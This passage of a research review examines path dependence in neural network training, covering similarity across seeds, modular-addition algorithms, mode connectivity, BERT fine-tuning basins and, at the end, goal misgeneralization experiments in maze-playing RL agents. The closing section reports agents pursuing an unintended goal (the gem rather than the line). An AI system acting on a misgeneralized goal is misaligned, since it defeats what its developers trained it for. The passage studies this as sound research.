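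Earlier studies of vision networks had disagreed. Gurnee and colleagues list one that found "very low similarity" between runs and others that found shared directions but not shared units. They distinguish several meanings of universality, which helps explain the conflict. Two networks may give the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information or have matching parts. Li's classifiers and the GPT-2 seeds appear to hold much of the same information but have far fewer matching parts, and the Pythia seeds show the same skill at different depths.

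The measure that Huh and colleagues used deserves a closer look. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why reinforcement learning makes models forget less, credits them with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both networks:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

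Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the two similarity tables after centering, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if inputs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks and 0 otherwise. Counting only these neighbouring pairs prevents a few very distant groups of inputs from dominating the score, as they can in CKA.

The formula in *RL's Razor*, however, uses the same $\alpha$ in the numerator and the denominator, so it ignores pairs that are neighbours in only one network. Two networks that shared just one pair of neighbours would score exactly 1 if both gave that pair a positive similarity. Using each network's own neighbours for its term in the denominator would fix this, because every neighbour that the other network lacks would then lower the score.

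A second objection is that ordinary CKA between unrelated layers rises with the number of units when the inputs stay the same, so wider models can seem to converge even when their representations are no more alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider classifiers resembled one another more, but such a rise counts as convergence only if it exceeds the rise in untrained or shuffled networks of the same widths.

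The evidence for convergence is also weaker in layers closer to the output. Bansal and colleagues trained some classifiers only to tell animals from objects, and others with half the labels randomized. The first half of these classifiers' layers still worked well in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but the later layers did not, so what a network learns in its later layers depends more on the labels it was trained on.

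## Small networks whose algorithms can be read in full

In some very small networks, researchers can work out the whole algorithm from the weights and see exactly what two runs have in common. Similarity measures such as CKA compare two networks without showing what either one computes. The usual test case is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. With $p = 12$ this is clock arithmetic: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers usually pick a prime for $p$, such as 59 or 113, train on some of the possible pairs and test on the rest.

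These networks often grok, memorising the training pairs long before they get the held-out pairs right. Hubinger cited grokking in a talk as evidence for low path dependence, but networks trained from different seeds could still learn different exact algorithms.

### Addition by rotation

A network can place each number on a circle, as on a clock, and store its two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles with the identities

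$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90° with coordinates (0, 1). The angle-addition identities give their sum a cosine of 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point.

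The neighbouring hours, 12 and 2, also score 0.87, which is close to the 1.00 of the right answer. A second circle can separate them. Suppose each hour moves 150° around this circle instead of 30°. Then 10 is at 60°, 3 is at 90°, and their sum is at 150°, which is again the position of 1. But 12 and 2 are now far from it:

| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | Score on the first circle | Score on the second circle | Total |
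|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

A circle's frequency is the number of places each step moves, here 1 and 5. For a prime $p$ there are $(p-1)/2$ different circles, which is 56 for $p = 113$. A handful of them is enough, so many different selections are possible.

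### One method, different components

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and its rule is to do one reordering after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups to see whether the networks learn one general method.

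The method they found uses matrices. Each element $a$ of a group can be assigned a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, which is a different use of the word from a network's pattern of internal activity. Every finite group has a short list of basic representations that can be combined to build all the others. For modular addition, apart from one or two trivial cases, these are rotations, one for each frequency. For S5, the simplest useful one is the sign, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another, the "standard" representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

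The network turns its two inputs into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, it is twice the cosine score from the clock.

In one S5 network, the sign and standard representations accounted for almost all of the input weights. Removing the standard representation's product $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden units raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found the same method in every group they tested, in simple networks and transformers, with four seeds each.

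They then trained 50 S5 networks that differed only in their seed. Most used the sign and standard representations, but some used others, and the number of representations also varied. The networks learned the sign representation first but learned the rest in varying order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the runs share a family of algorithms but the specific components are somewhat arbitrary. Strong universality would require the same components in every run.

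Simplicity does not fully explain which representations a run learns. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn nothing larger than 4 × 4 matrices, the smallest size that gives each of the 120 reorderings its own matrix, but the networks commonly learned 5 × 5 ones. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than a variant of the same size that performs better for the same total weight.

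The network's design affects how much the seed can change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network with 512 hidden units, trained with $p = 23$, in which each unit settled on one frequency and the units together covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a similar even spread over 1,024 units for a group of 15 elements. If every run uses every frequency, runs can't differ in which frequencies they use, though individual units still can. According to Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within a unit based on their strength and alignment in its starting weights. Memana also shows that a network with only one hidden unit need not settle on a single frequency.

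In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculate from the group alone, before training, which small part of the space of possible input encodings a network should end up using. Twenty runs on the group S5 all memorised their training data within 390 steps, but they began to generalise anywhere between step 27,600 and step 160,500. When Jeong and colleagues confined the encodings to the calculated part from the start, the median step at which generalisation began fell from 64,050 to 150. They conclude that the seed and the choice of training pairs affect how long the search takes but not where it ends. For S5, their theory gives two equally small smallest solutions, both with 4 × 4 matrices. The 5 × 5 matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' runs suggest that networks are not limited to these two. Jeong and colleagues' wider definition allows 5 × 5 matrices, but their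 smallest solutions do not include them.

Researchers also disagree about which algorithm the networks learn. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed networks trained on the reorderings of five objects (S5) and of six, and concluded that the networks use subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as all the reorderings that leave the fifth object in place. Its cosets are shifted copies, such as all the reorderings that move the fifth object to first place. Knowing which cosets contain the answer rules out candidates until one remains. Jeong and colleagues credit later work by Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two accounts.

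### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on modular addition with $p = 59$. They call the rotation method the Clock. It requires multiplying a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which a transformer's attention can do. A version trained with attention fixed to give every token the same weight solved the task with a different method, the Pizza.

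The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. For some pairs the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, 180° away, but doubling the angle removes the difference. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the circle into slices. Ordinary hidden units can approximate the doubling with absolute values, so the network doesn't need multiplication.

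The two methods give each candidate $c$ different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the angle between successive numbers. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is about 0.26 for 10 and 3 and zero for opposite hours. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd $p$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three got 100%.

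Zhong and colleagues identified which method a network used by checking whether the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means that this difference explains all the variation in the score, the value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and its attention rate, which runs from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Low rates led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock, and the researchers suggest this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers but does little to strengthen attention. Their measures change gradually near the boundary, which suggests that some networks use the Clock on some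 circles and the Pizza on others, so the two types may not be fully distinct clusters.

This comparison includes only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. These were about a third of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and many of them also got every held-out sum right. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

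### A single abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a remainder problem into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine the remainder on division by 12. For example, 10 + 3 leaves 1 on division by 3 and by 4. Of the numbers from 0 to 11, only 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave 1 on division by 3, and of these only 1 also leaves 1 on division by 4, so 10 + 3 leaves 1 on division by 12.

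Each set is a coset, and a circle of the right frequency puts all the coset's members at the same point. If $p$ is prime, no two numbers share a point, but some are close together, and McCracken and colleagues call a group of these neighbours an approximate coset. Each hidden unit responds to sums in one such group, and units with several frequencies together narrow the possible answers to one.

They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

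$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $p = 59$, a probability of 90% and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives five frequencies. If $p$ is a thousand times larger, the network needs only 11. Earlier studies had found three to seven in networks with trainable input encodings, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number grew with the logarithm of $p$ in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks. The strategy doesn't determine which frequencies a run uses, so the variation Chughtai and colleagues found between seeds remains.

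The abstraction explains less than it may seem to, because its central definition is very broad. An approximate coset can extend any number of steps in either direction, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit whose response is a wave satisfies their theorem about cosets. They have stronger evidence for a narrower claim, since many networks of different depths kept their accuracy when they replaced the signals entering the hidden units with fitted waves.

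In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They trained hundreds of networks and examined the signals entering the first layer of hidden units. With both fixed and ordinary attention, these signals formed the filled disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts. So did the signals in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. But Zhong and colleagues had based their distinction on output scores and gradients rather than on these signals, and by those measures their two networks clearly differed.

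### Sudden and steady learning

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, tested whether a network that learns suddenly after a long period of memorising (grokking) ends up different from one that learns steadily. They kept the data and network design the same and multiplied the starting weights by different factors. Large starting weights led to grokking, while with small ones training and test accuracy rose together.

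One task was modular addition with $p = 113$. The other used the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, with a 16 × 16 grid of spins that each point up or down. The network had to tell whether a grid came from the ordered phase, where the spins tend to align, or the disordered one. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, adds a third task, recognising the handwritten digits of MNIST. It reports the same overall result but gives no figures for it.

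In both of the detailed experiments, sudden and steady learning mostly led to the same features. In modular addition, each hidden unit responded mainly to one frequency. In the Ising task, units in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. The experimenters had chosen training grids that made energy a better guide than the balance of up and down spins, so the choice of data partly explains the agreement. In three of the runs that grokked, some units tracked that balance instead.

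The networks differed in how efficiently they stored these features, which Manning-Coe and colleagues measured by setting the smallest weights to zero and seeing how far accuracy fell. In modular addition, steady learning could produce networks that needed far fewer weights. In the most extreme case, a network needed 5% of its weights to stay 95% accurate, while one with starting weights twice as large needed 32%. However, the single-frequency pattern had almost broken down in the most compressible networks, so "same features" describes them poorly. The advantage of steady learning disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the Ising task.

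### The level of description

McCracken and colleagues classify similarities between networks much as Gurnee and colleagues did. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. On Chughtai and colleagues' account, two S5 networks with different representations solve the same problem by the same procedure but with different parts. Zhong and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as different procedures, while McCracken and colleagues treat them as versions of the same procedure.

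For studying path dependence, the useful level of description is the one that lets a researcher predict something about the next run. Knowing the abstract strategy, a researcher can predict that a network trained from a new seed will use a handful of frequencies, but not which sums it will answer with the smallest margin. In a Pizza network, those sums depend on which numbers are nearly opposite each other on its circles, which in turn depends on the frequencies the network learned in that run.

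Even so, small margins don't cause wrong answers in the successful runs. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 possible questions, and every successful run answers all of them correctly. That leaves no unfamiliar inputs on which two such runs could behave differently, as the BERT copies did on HANS. The experiments therefore can't show whether differences in internal components would lead to different behaviour in a large model.

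Chughtai and colleagues did not test large models, but they hope that real tasks also have a limited set of features, like a periodic table, and that each run uses some of them. Mathematicians can prove that a finite group has finitely many basic representations and list them before training begins, but nobody has a comparable list of the features a language model could learn from text.

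## How early in training a run's outcome is fixed

Two runs with different seeds differ from the first step, so comparing the finished networks cannot show when their outcomes were settled. Researchers can find this out by copying a single run partway through training and letting the copies finish separately. If the copies end up equivalent, the first part of training had already fixed the result.

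### The forking experiment

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained image classifiers for some number of steps, made two copies of each, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and random augmentations. They repeated the experiment, making the copies at many other steps.

To compare the two sets of final weights, they tested the networks that lie between them. A point on the straight line between weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is a mixture of the two, and the midpoint is their plain average. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises along this line:

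$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big)$$

Frankle and colleagues used the error rate in place of the loss $L$. Suppose the two copies get 8% and 10% of test images wrong, an average of 9%. If the worst network on the line gets 54% wrong, the barrier is 54 − 9 = 45 points. If no network on the line gets more than 10% wrong, the barrier is 1 point. They treated anything under 2 points as no barrier, and called two networks without a barrier linearly mode connected. The line has to be straight for the test to mean much, because earlier studies had found that curved paths of low loss join even networks trained from different starting weights.

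A small network for handwritten digits was connected even when they forked it before the first step. For the larger networks, a fork at the start led to copies so far apart that the networks between them did no better than random guessing. Later forks did better:

| Network and data | Fork after which the copies stay connected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
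| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, the ImageNet networks had slightly higher barriers, so ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork tested.

Copies forked late in training have little time to drift apart, so the barrier between them has to shrink eventually, whatever the network has learned. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the fork and trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length. The barriers were the same as before, so the shorter training time doesn't explain the result.

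A second experiment suggests that the early steps are useful. Frankle and colleagues removed most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained this smaller network. For ResNet-20, it was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the full network. When they instead reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, the smaller network could match the full one, and its forked copies were also connected.

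### A change to one weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies received different random data at every step after the fork. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a difference is enough to make the copies diverge. They gave both copies the same data in the same order, removed hardware noise, and changed the weights of one copy once. Without that change, the two copies finished identical.

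In experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their initial size led to a large barrier, even when the change was to a single weight. Half a percent of the way through training, changes of the same size had much less effect. After the halfway point, only a change of about 10% of the initial size led to any barrier.

Summers and Dinneen had already shown that changing one weight by one bit produces as much variation as a new seed. Kwok and colleagues add that runs are this sensitive mainly in their first steps. They find that the sensitivity fades after 0.5% of training, earlier than the 3% Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20, presumably because a single small change disturbs a run less than different data at every later step.

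At the start of training, the direction of the change hardly mattered. Random noise in every direction and an extra step on a random batch of images both led to large barriers. Later, the direction did matter, so a network that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand another. The comparison with chaos theory in the paper's title is loose because, unlike in the textbook case, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially.

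Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a shallower, wider network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers from changes made at the first step. The evidence on other settings is less clear. The main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduces it, while the appendix reports the opposite for both.

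The first few percent of training fixes the region of low loss, often called a basin, in which a run will end. Kwok and colleagues found that the internal activity of copies with no barrier between them still differed somewhat, and two such networks can give different answers to individual images.

### Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Take a network with two hidden units,

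$$f(x) = \max(0,\,w_1x) + \max(0,\,w_2x)$$

With weights (1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and the output is the absolute value of $x$. With weights (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the output is the same. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the output is then 0 for every input. On the inputs 1 and −1, the squared error is 0 at both ends of the line between the two sets of weights and 1 at its midpoint. Swapping the second network's units makes it identical to the first and removes this barrier.

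Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most barriers are of this kind. As *REPAIR* (2022) formally states the conjecture, a training run of a sufficiently wide network will with high probability end in a set of solutions in which any two have almost no barrier between them after the neurons of one are reordered. If this is true, separate runs of a wide network end in effectively the same basin.

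Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the conjecture on networks trained from different starting weights and data orders. They could not try every ordering, because ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of them. Their fastest method looks for the ordering $\pi$ that brings the weights of network B closest to those of network A, which is the same as maximising

$$\theta_A \cdot \pi(\theta_B)$$

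Reordering the units in one layer changes the order of the next layer's inputs, so the layers cannot be solved separately. The method therefore fixes the order in all layers but one, finds the best order for that one, and repeats this with other layers until nothing improves. This takes seconds or minutes, but it may miss the best overall ordering.

On handwritten digits, the reordering removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, it did so for wide ResNets but not for those of ordinary width. On ImageNet, it lowered the barrier by 67%. It failed early in training, when the networks had learned little.

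*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports the same effect of width in simpler networks. Reordering removed the barrier between wide networks, but the search found no ordering that removed it between narrower ones, which the paper takes as a sign that the solutions are "genuinely different". However, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, a failed search doesn't rule out a suitable ordering, and there are so many orderings that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for a realistic network.

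Averaging itself may also cause some of the barrier that remains after reordering. *REPAIR* found that neurons in an averaged network respond less to the input in deeper layers, until their outputs are nearly constant in the deepest ones. An averaged network can fail for this reason even if the two original networks learned much the same thing.

There is also evidence against the strongest reading of the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss solutions by hand that no reordering can connect, so the single basin, where it exists, comes from the way gradient descent searches and not from the network's design. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that earlier evidence covered only pairs of networks. Network A might align with B under one ordering and with C under another, without any single ordering that works for both. The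 paper found that barriers among three networks fell as width increased, and it presents this as the first evidence that a single ordering may be enough under some conditions.

The objection is weaker for forked copies, because their neurons start in the same places. Kwok and colleagues applied Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method to their copies, and the barriers did not shrink at all. The same method usually shrinks barriers at least partly between networks with different starting weights, so they conclude that the copies had learned different functions. They accept that a better search might still find an ordering of the neurons that shrinks the barriers.

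### Fine-tuned models that fall into separate groups

Fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model is also a forking experiment, with the fork at the end of pretraining. Earlier studies of image models had found that all the copies finished in the same basin, as one might expect after long pretraining. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions among text models. They used McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, which scored similarly on MNLI but differently on HANS.

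For every pair of copies, they evaluated the networks at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between their weights and recorded the largest barrier along it. They used only the losses on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. An algorithm then sorted the copies into two groups so that barriers were low within each group and high between them. The smaller group had twelve copies.

They did the same for two other tasks. One was to recognise duplicate questions, scored by F1, which balances missed duplicates against false alarms. The other was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, scored by a correlation with the right answers. Each task has an unfamiliar test as well as an ordinary one:

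| Task and test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary test (MNLI accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Inference, pairs where lexical overlap fails (HANS accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions, reordered words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality, ordinary test (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammaticality, unfamiliar sentences (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

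The inference task gives the clearest result. All twelve copies in the smaller group relied heavily on shared words, as though word order did not matter. The larger group did better on sentence pairs where this strategy fails, but it was more likely to fall for the constituent shortcut, which is to assume that a premise implies any complete phrase inside it. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger group as aware of syntax and the smaller one as unaware of it, although neither group had learned the right rule.

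The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. For duplicate questions, the ordinary test separates the two groups more cleanly than the unfamiliar one, so the groups may differ in general quality rather than in strategy. For grammaticality, the smaller group is a single run out of 48, which is too few to establish a pattern, though that run was also the best on unfamiliar sentences.

The two groups probably aren't reordered versions of each other. When Juneja and colleagues applied Ainsworth and colleagues' matching, the best match left every neuron where it was. They also joined the groups by curved paths on which the ordinary loss hardly changed. Networks along one such path did worse on HANS, so many solutions with a good ordinary loss handle unfamiliar sentences badly.

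Juneja and colleagues also followed the duplicate-question copies through fine-tuning. Copies near the border between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, but copies well inside either group moved closer to its centre, which is what Hebbar and Hubinger meant by stable clusters. Juneja and colleagues suggest that someone could predict a copy's final strategy before fine-tuning ends, and perhaps without unfamiliar test data, since groups based on the training loss alone also predicted accuracy on HANS.

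Juneja and colleagues first trained only the new classifier layer, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network. The first stage has a single best solution, so every run should begin the second stage from about the same point. This shrank the barriers and removed the strong split into two groups. Much of the difference between strategies therefore seems to arise in the first steps of ordinary fine-tuning, while the classifier is still random.

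### How long the starting weights matter

The forking experiments show which basin a run ends in, but not whether its starting weights affect how well the final network performs. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by training ResNets on CIFAR-10 with the random starting weights multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They used ten seeds for each factor and measured the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst factors.

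With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every group of runs got more than 99.5% of the training images right. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reduced the gap from about 26 points to 4.3. Two related methods did about as well.

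Plain gradient descent could also erase the effect with different settings:

| Settings for plain gradient descent, batch size 128 | Gap between best and worst starting scale (points) |
|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Standard tuned recipe | 0.0 |

Das and colleagues explain this by how much regularization builds up over a run, by which they mean any pressure towards simpler solutions. For the random noise of small batches, the build-up is roughly

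$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ the learning rate at step $k$. Going from 300 to 5,000 epochs multiplies this by about 17, while raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies it by 10,000. This is why a larger learning rate helped and a longer run did not.

A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights shrinks them by a factor of $1-\lambda\eta_k$ at step $k$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, so a fraction of about $e^{-\lambda\sum_k\eta_k}$ of the starting weights remains after training. At a batch size of 128, 300 epochs are more than 100,000 steps. If the learning rate starts at 0.01 and averages half that, a penalty of 0.01 makes $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$ at least 5. That leaves less than 1% of the starting weights, which fits the gap of 0.3 points.

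Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and averaged over seeds, so their result doesn't show that runs with different seeds become alike. Kwok and colleagues used a similar learning rate of 0.1, with and without weight decay, and still found that tiny early changes led to loss barriers between runs. The standard recipe can therefore remove the effect of the starting weights' scale on average accuracy, even though small early changes still affect which basin a run reaches.

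### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more predictable?

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk used results of this kind to argue that fine-tuning large language models is probably path-dependent, because their pretraining stops far from convergence, the point at which further training would bring little improvement. He wrote the post in about two hours and described its conclusions as speculation that experiments could test.

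Kirk starts from the idea that linearly connected models rely on similar features of the data, which earlier work had reported for image models and Juneja and colleagues had reported for BERT. If so, a training process that always produces connected models is roughly path-independent. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often not connected, but Kirk thinks copies of RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained for much longer, usually are. As evidence, he cites model souping, in which researchers average the weights of several fine-tuned copies. Souping works only if the averaged model has low loss, and it had worked for RoBERTa.

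Kirk infers that large language models are closer to BERT than to RoBERTa, because most of them at the time saw their training text only once. He therefore expects different fine-tuning runs to generalise in different ways. He suggests this may be because many combinations of features work equally well for fine-tuning after brief pretraining, while longer pretraining makes one combination stand out. He also notes that OpenAI researchers trained their early reward models with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best, which would be pointless if the seed made no difference.

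If Kirk is right, a developer can't predict how a fine-tuned model will generalise from the training procedure alone, and would have to inspect the model's internals. Longer pretraining would make the outcome more predictable, though not necessarily better. He also thinks variation between runs is useful to a developer who plans to reject models that fail an internal inspection, because if the runs were all alike, they might all fail.

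The RoBERTa evidence is weaker than Kirk thought. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa copies do better on HANS and don't split into clear groups, but the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT copies. Zhou, Savova and Wang's RoBERTa models also disagreed often on at least one task when only the fine-tuning seed differed.

The link between barriers and features is also uncertain. Kirk relies on the claim that connected models use similar features. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a proof of the converse, that models which cannot be connected use different features. Kirk needs the first claim to call RoBERTa's fine-tuning path-independent and the second to call BERT's path-dependent. As the network with two hidden units showed, two models with a barrier between them may still be connectable once their hidden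 units are reordered.

Kwok and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining length directly by fine-tuning from checkpoints saved at different times. They made a small change to one of two copies and measured the barrier at the end:

- *ResNet-50, pretrained on one CIFAR dataset and fine-tuned on the other*: longer pretraining reduced the barriers almost to zero, as Kirk would expect.
- *MultiBERTs, checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps*: longer pretraining did not consistently help. On two of the five tasks, the fully pretrained model had the largest barriers.
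- *OLMo with a billion weights, checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens*: on school mathematics problems, longer pretraining could reduce stability.
- *Vision transformers*: a model with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it.

The MultiBERTs result is especially hard to reconcile with Kirk's view. The models went through their text about 100 times in full pretraining, so by 20,000 steps they had gone through it roughly once, like the large models he had in mind. On the two exceptional tasks, the models at 20,000 steps were more stable under fine-tuning than the finished ones but less accurate, with 84% against 91% on one task. Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long pretraining makes a model brittle because it fits the pretraining text too closely.

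These experiments used only two runs for each fine-tuning condition, and the OLMo model is tiny compared with the systems Kirk was writing about. The results count against his explanation more than his conclusion, since fine-tuning can be path-dependent even if longer pretraining doesn't fix that. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often picked different answers even when they shared a pretraining run. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers only on data of the same kind as the fine-tuning data. A full test of Kirk's prediction would require fine-tuning many copies from each checkpoint and comparing how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

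## Whether different runs learn different goals

Disagreement rates and loss barriers show that two runs differ, but not whether they learned different goals. Testing this requires a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. The training levels of the coin game never included one.

### Separating preference from competence

An agent may miss a coin in a new place because it can't navigate a level that looks unlike the ones it trained on, which would not be goal misgeneralization. A test therefore has to measure competence (how efficiently the agent reaches anything) separately from preference (which thing it goes to). One way to measure preference is to offer two objects at once, each with one of two features that always appeared together in training.

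Di Langosco and colleagues ran such a test in 2022. They trained agents to find a yellow line in mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, then put them in new mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so that one object matched the original goal in colour and the other in shape. The agents reliably went for the gem across several seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reproduce this result and found a problem with it. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the red line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. When the agent couldn't see the line, its failure to go to it isn't evidence that it preferred the gem.

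Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. The mazes had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

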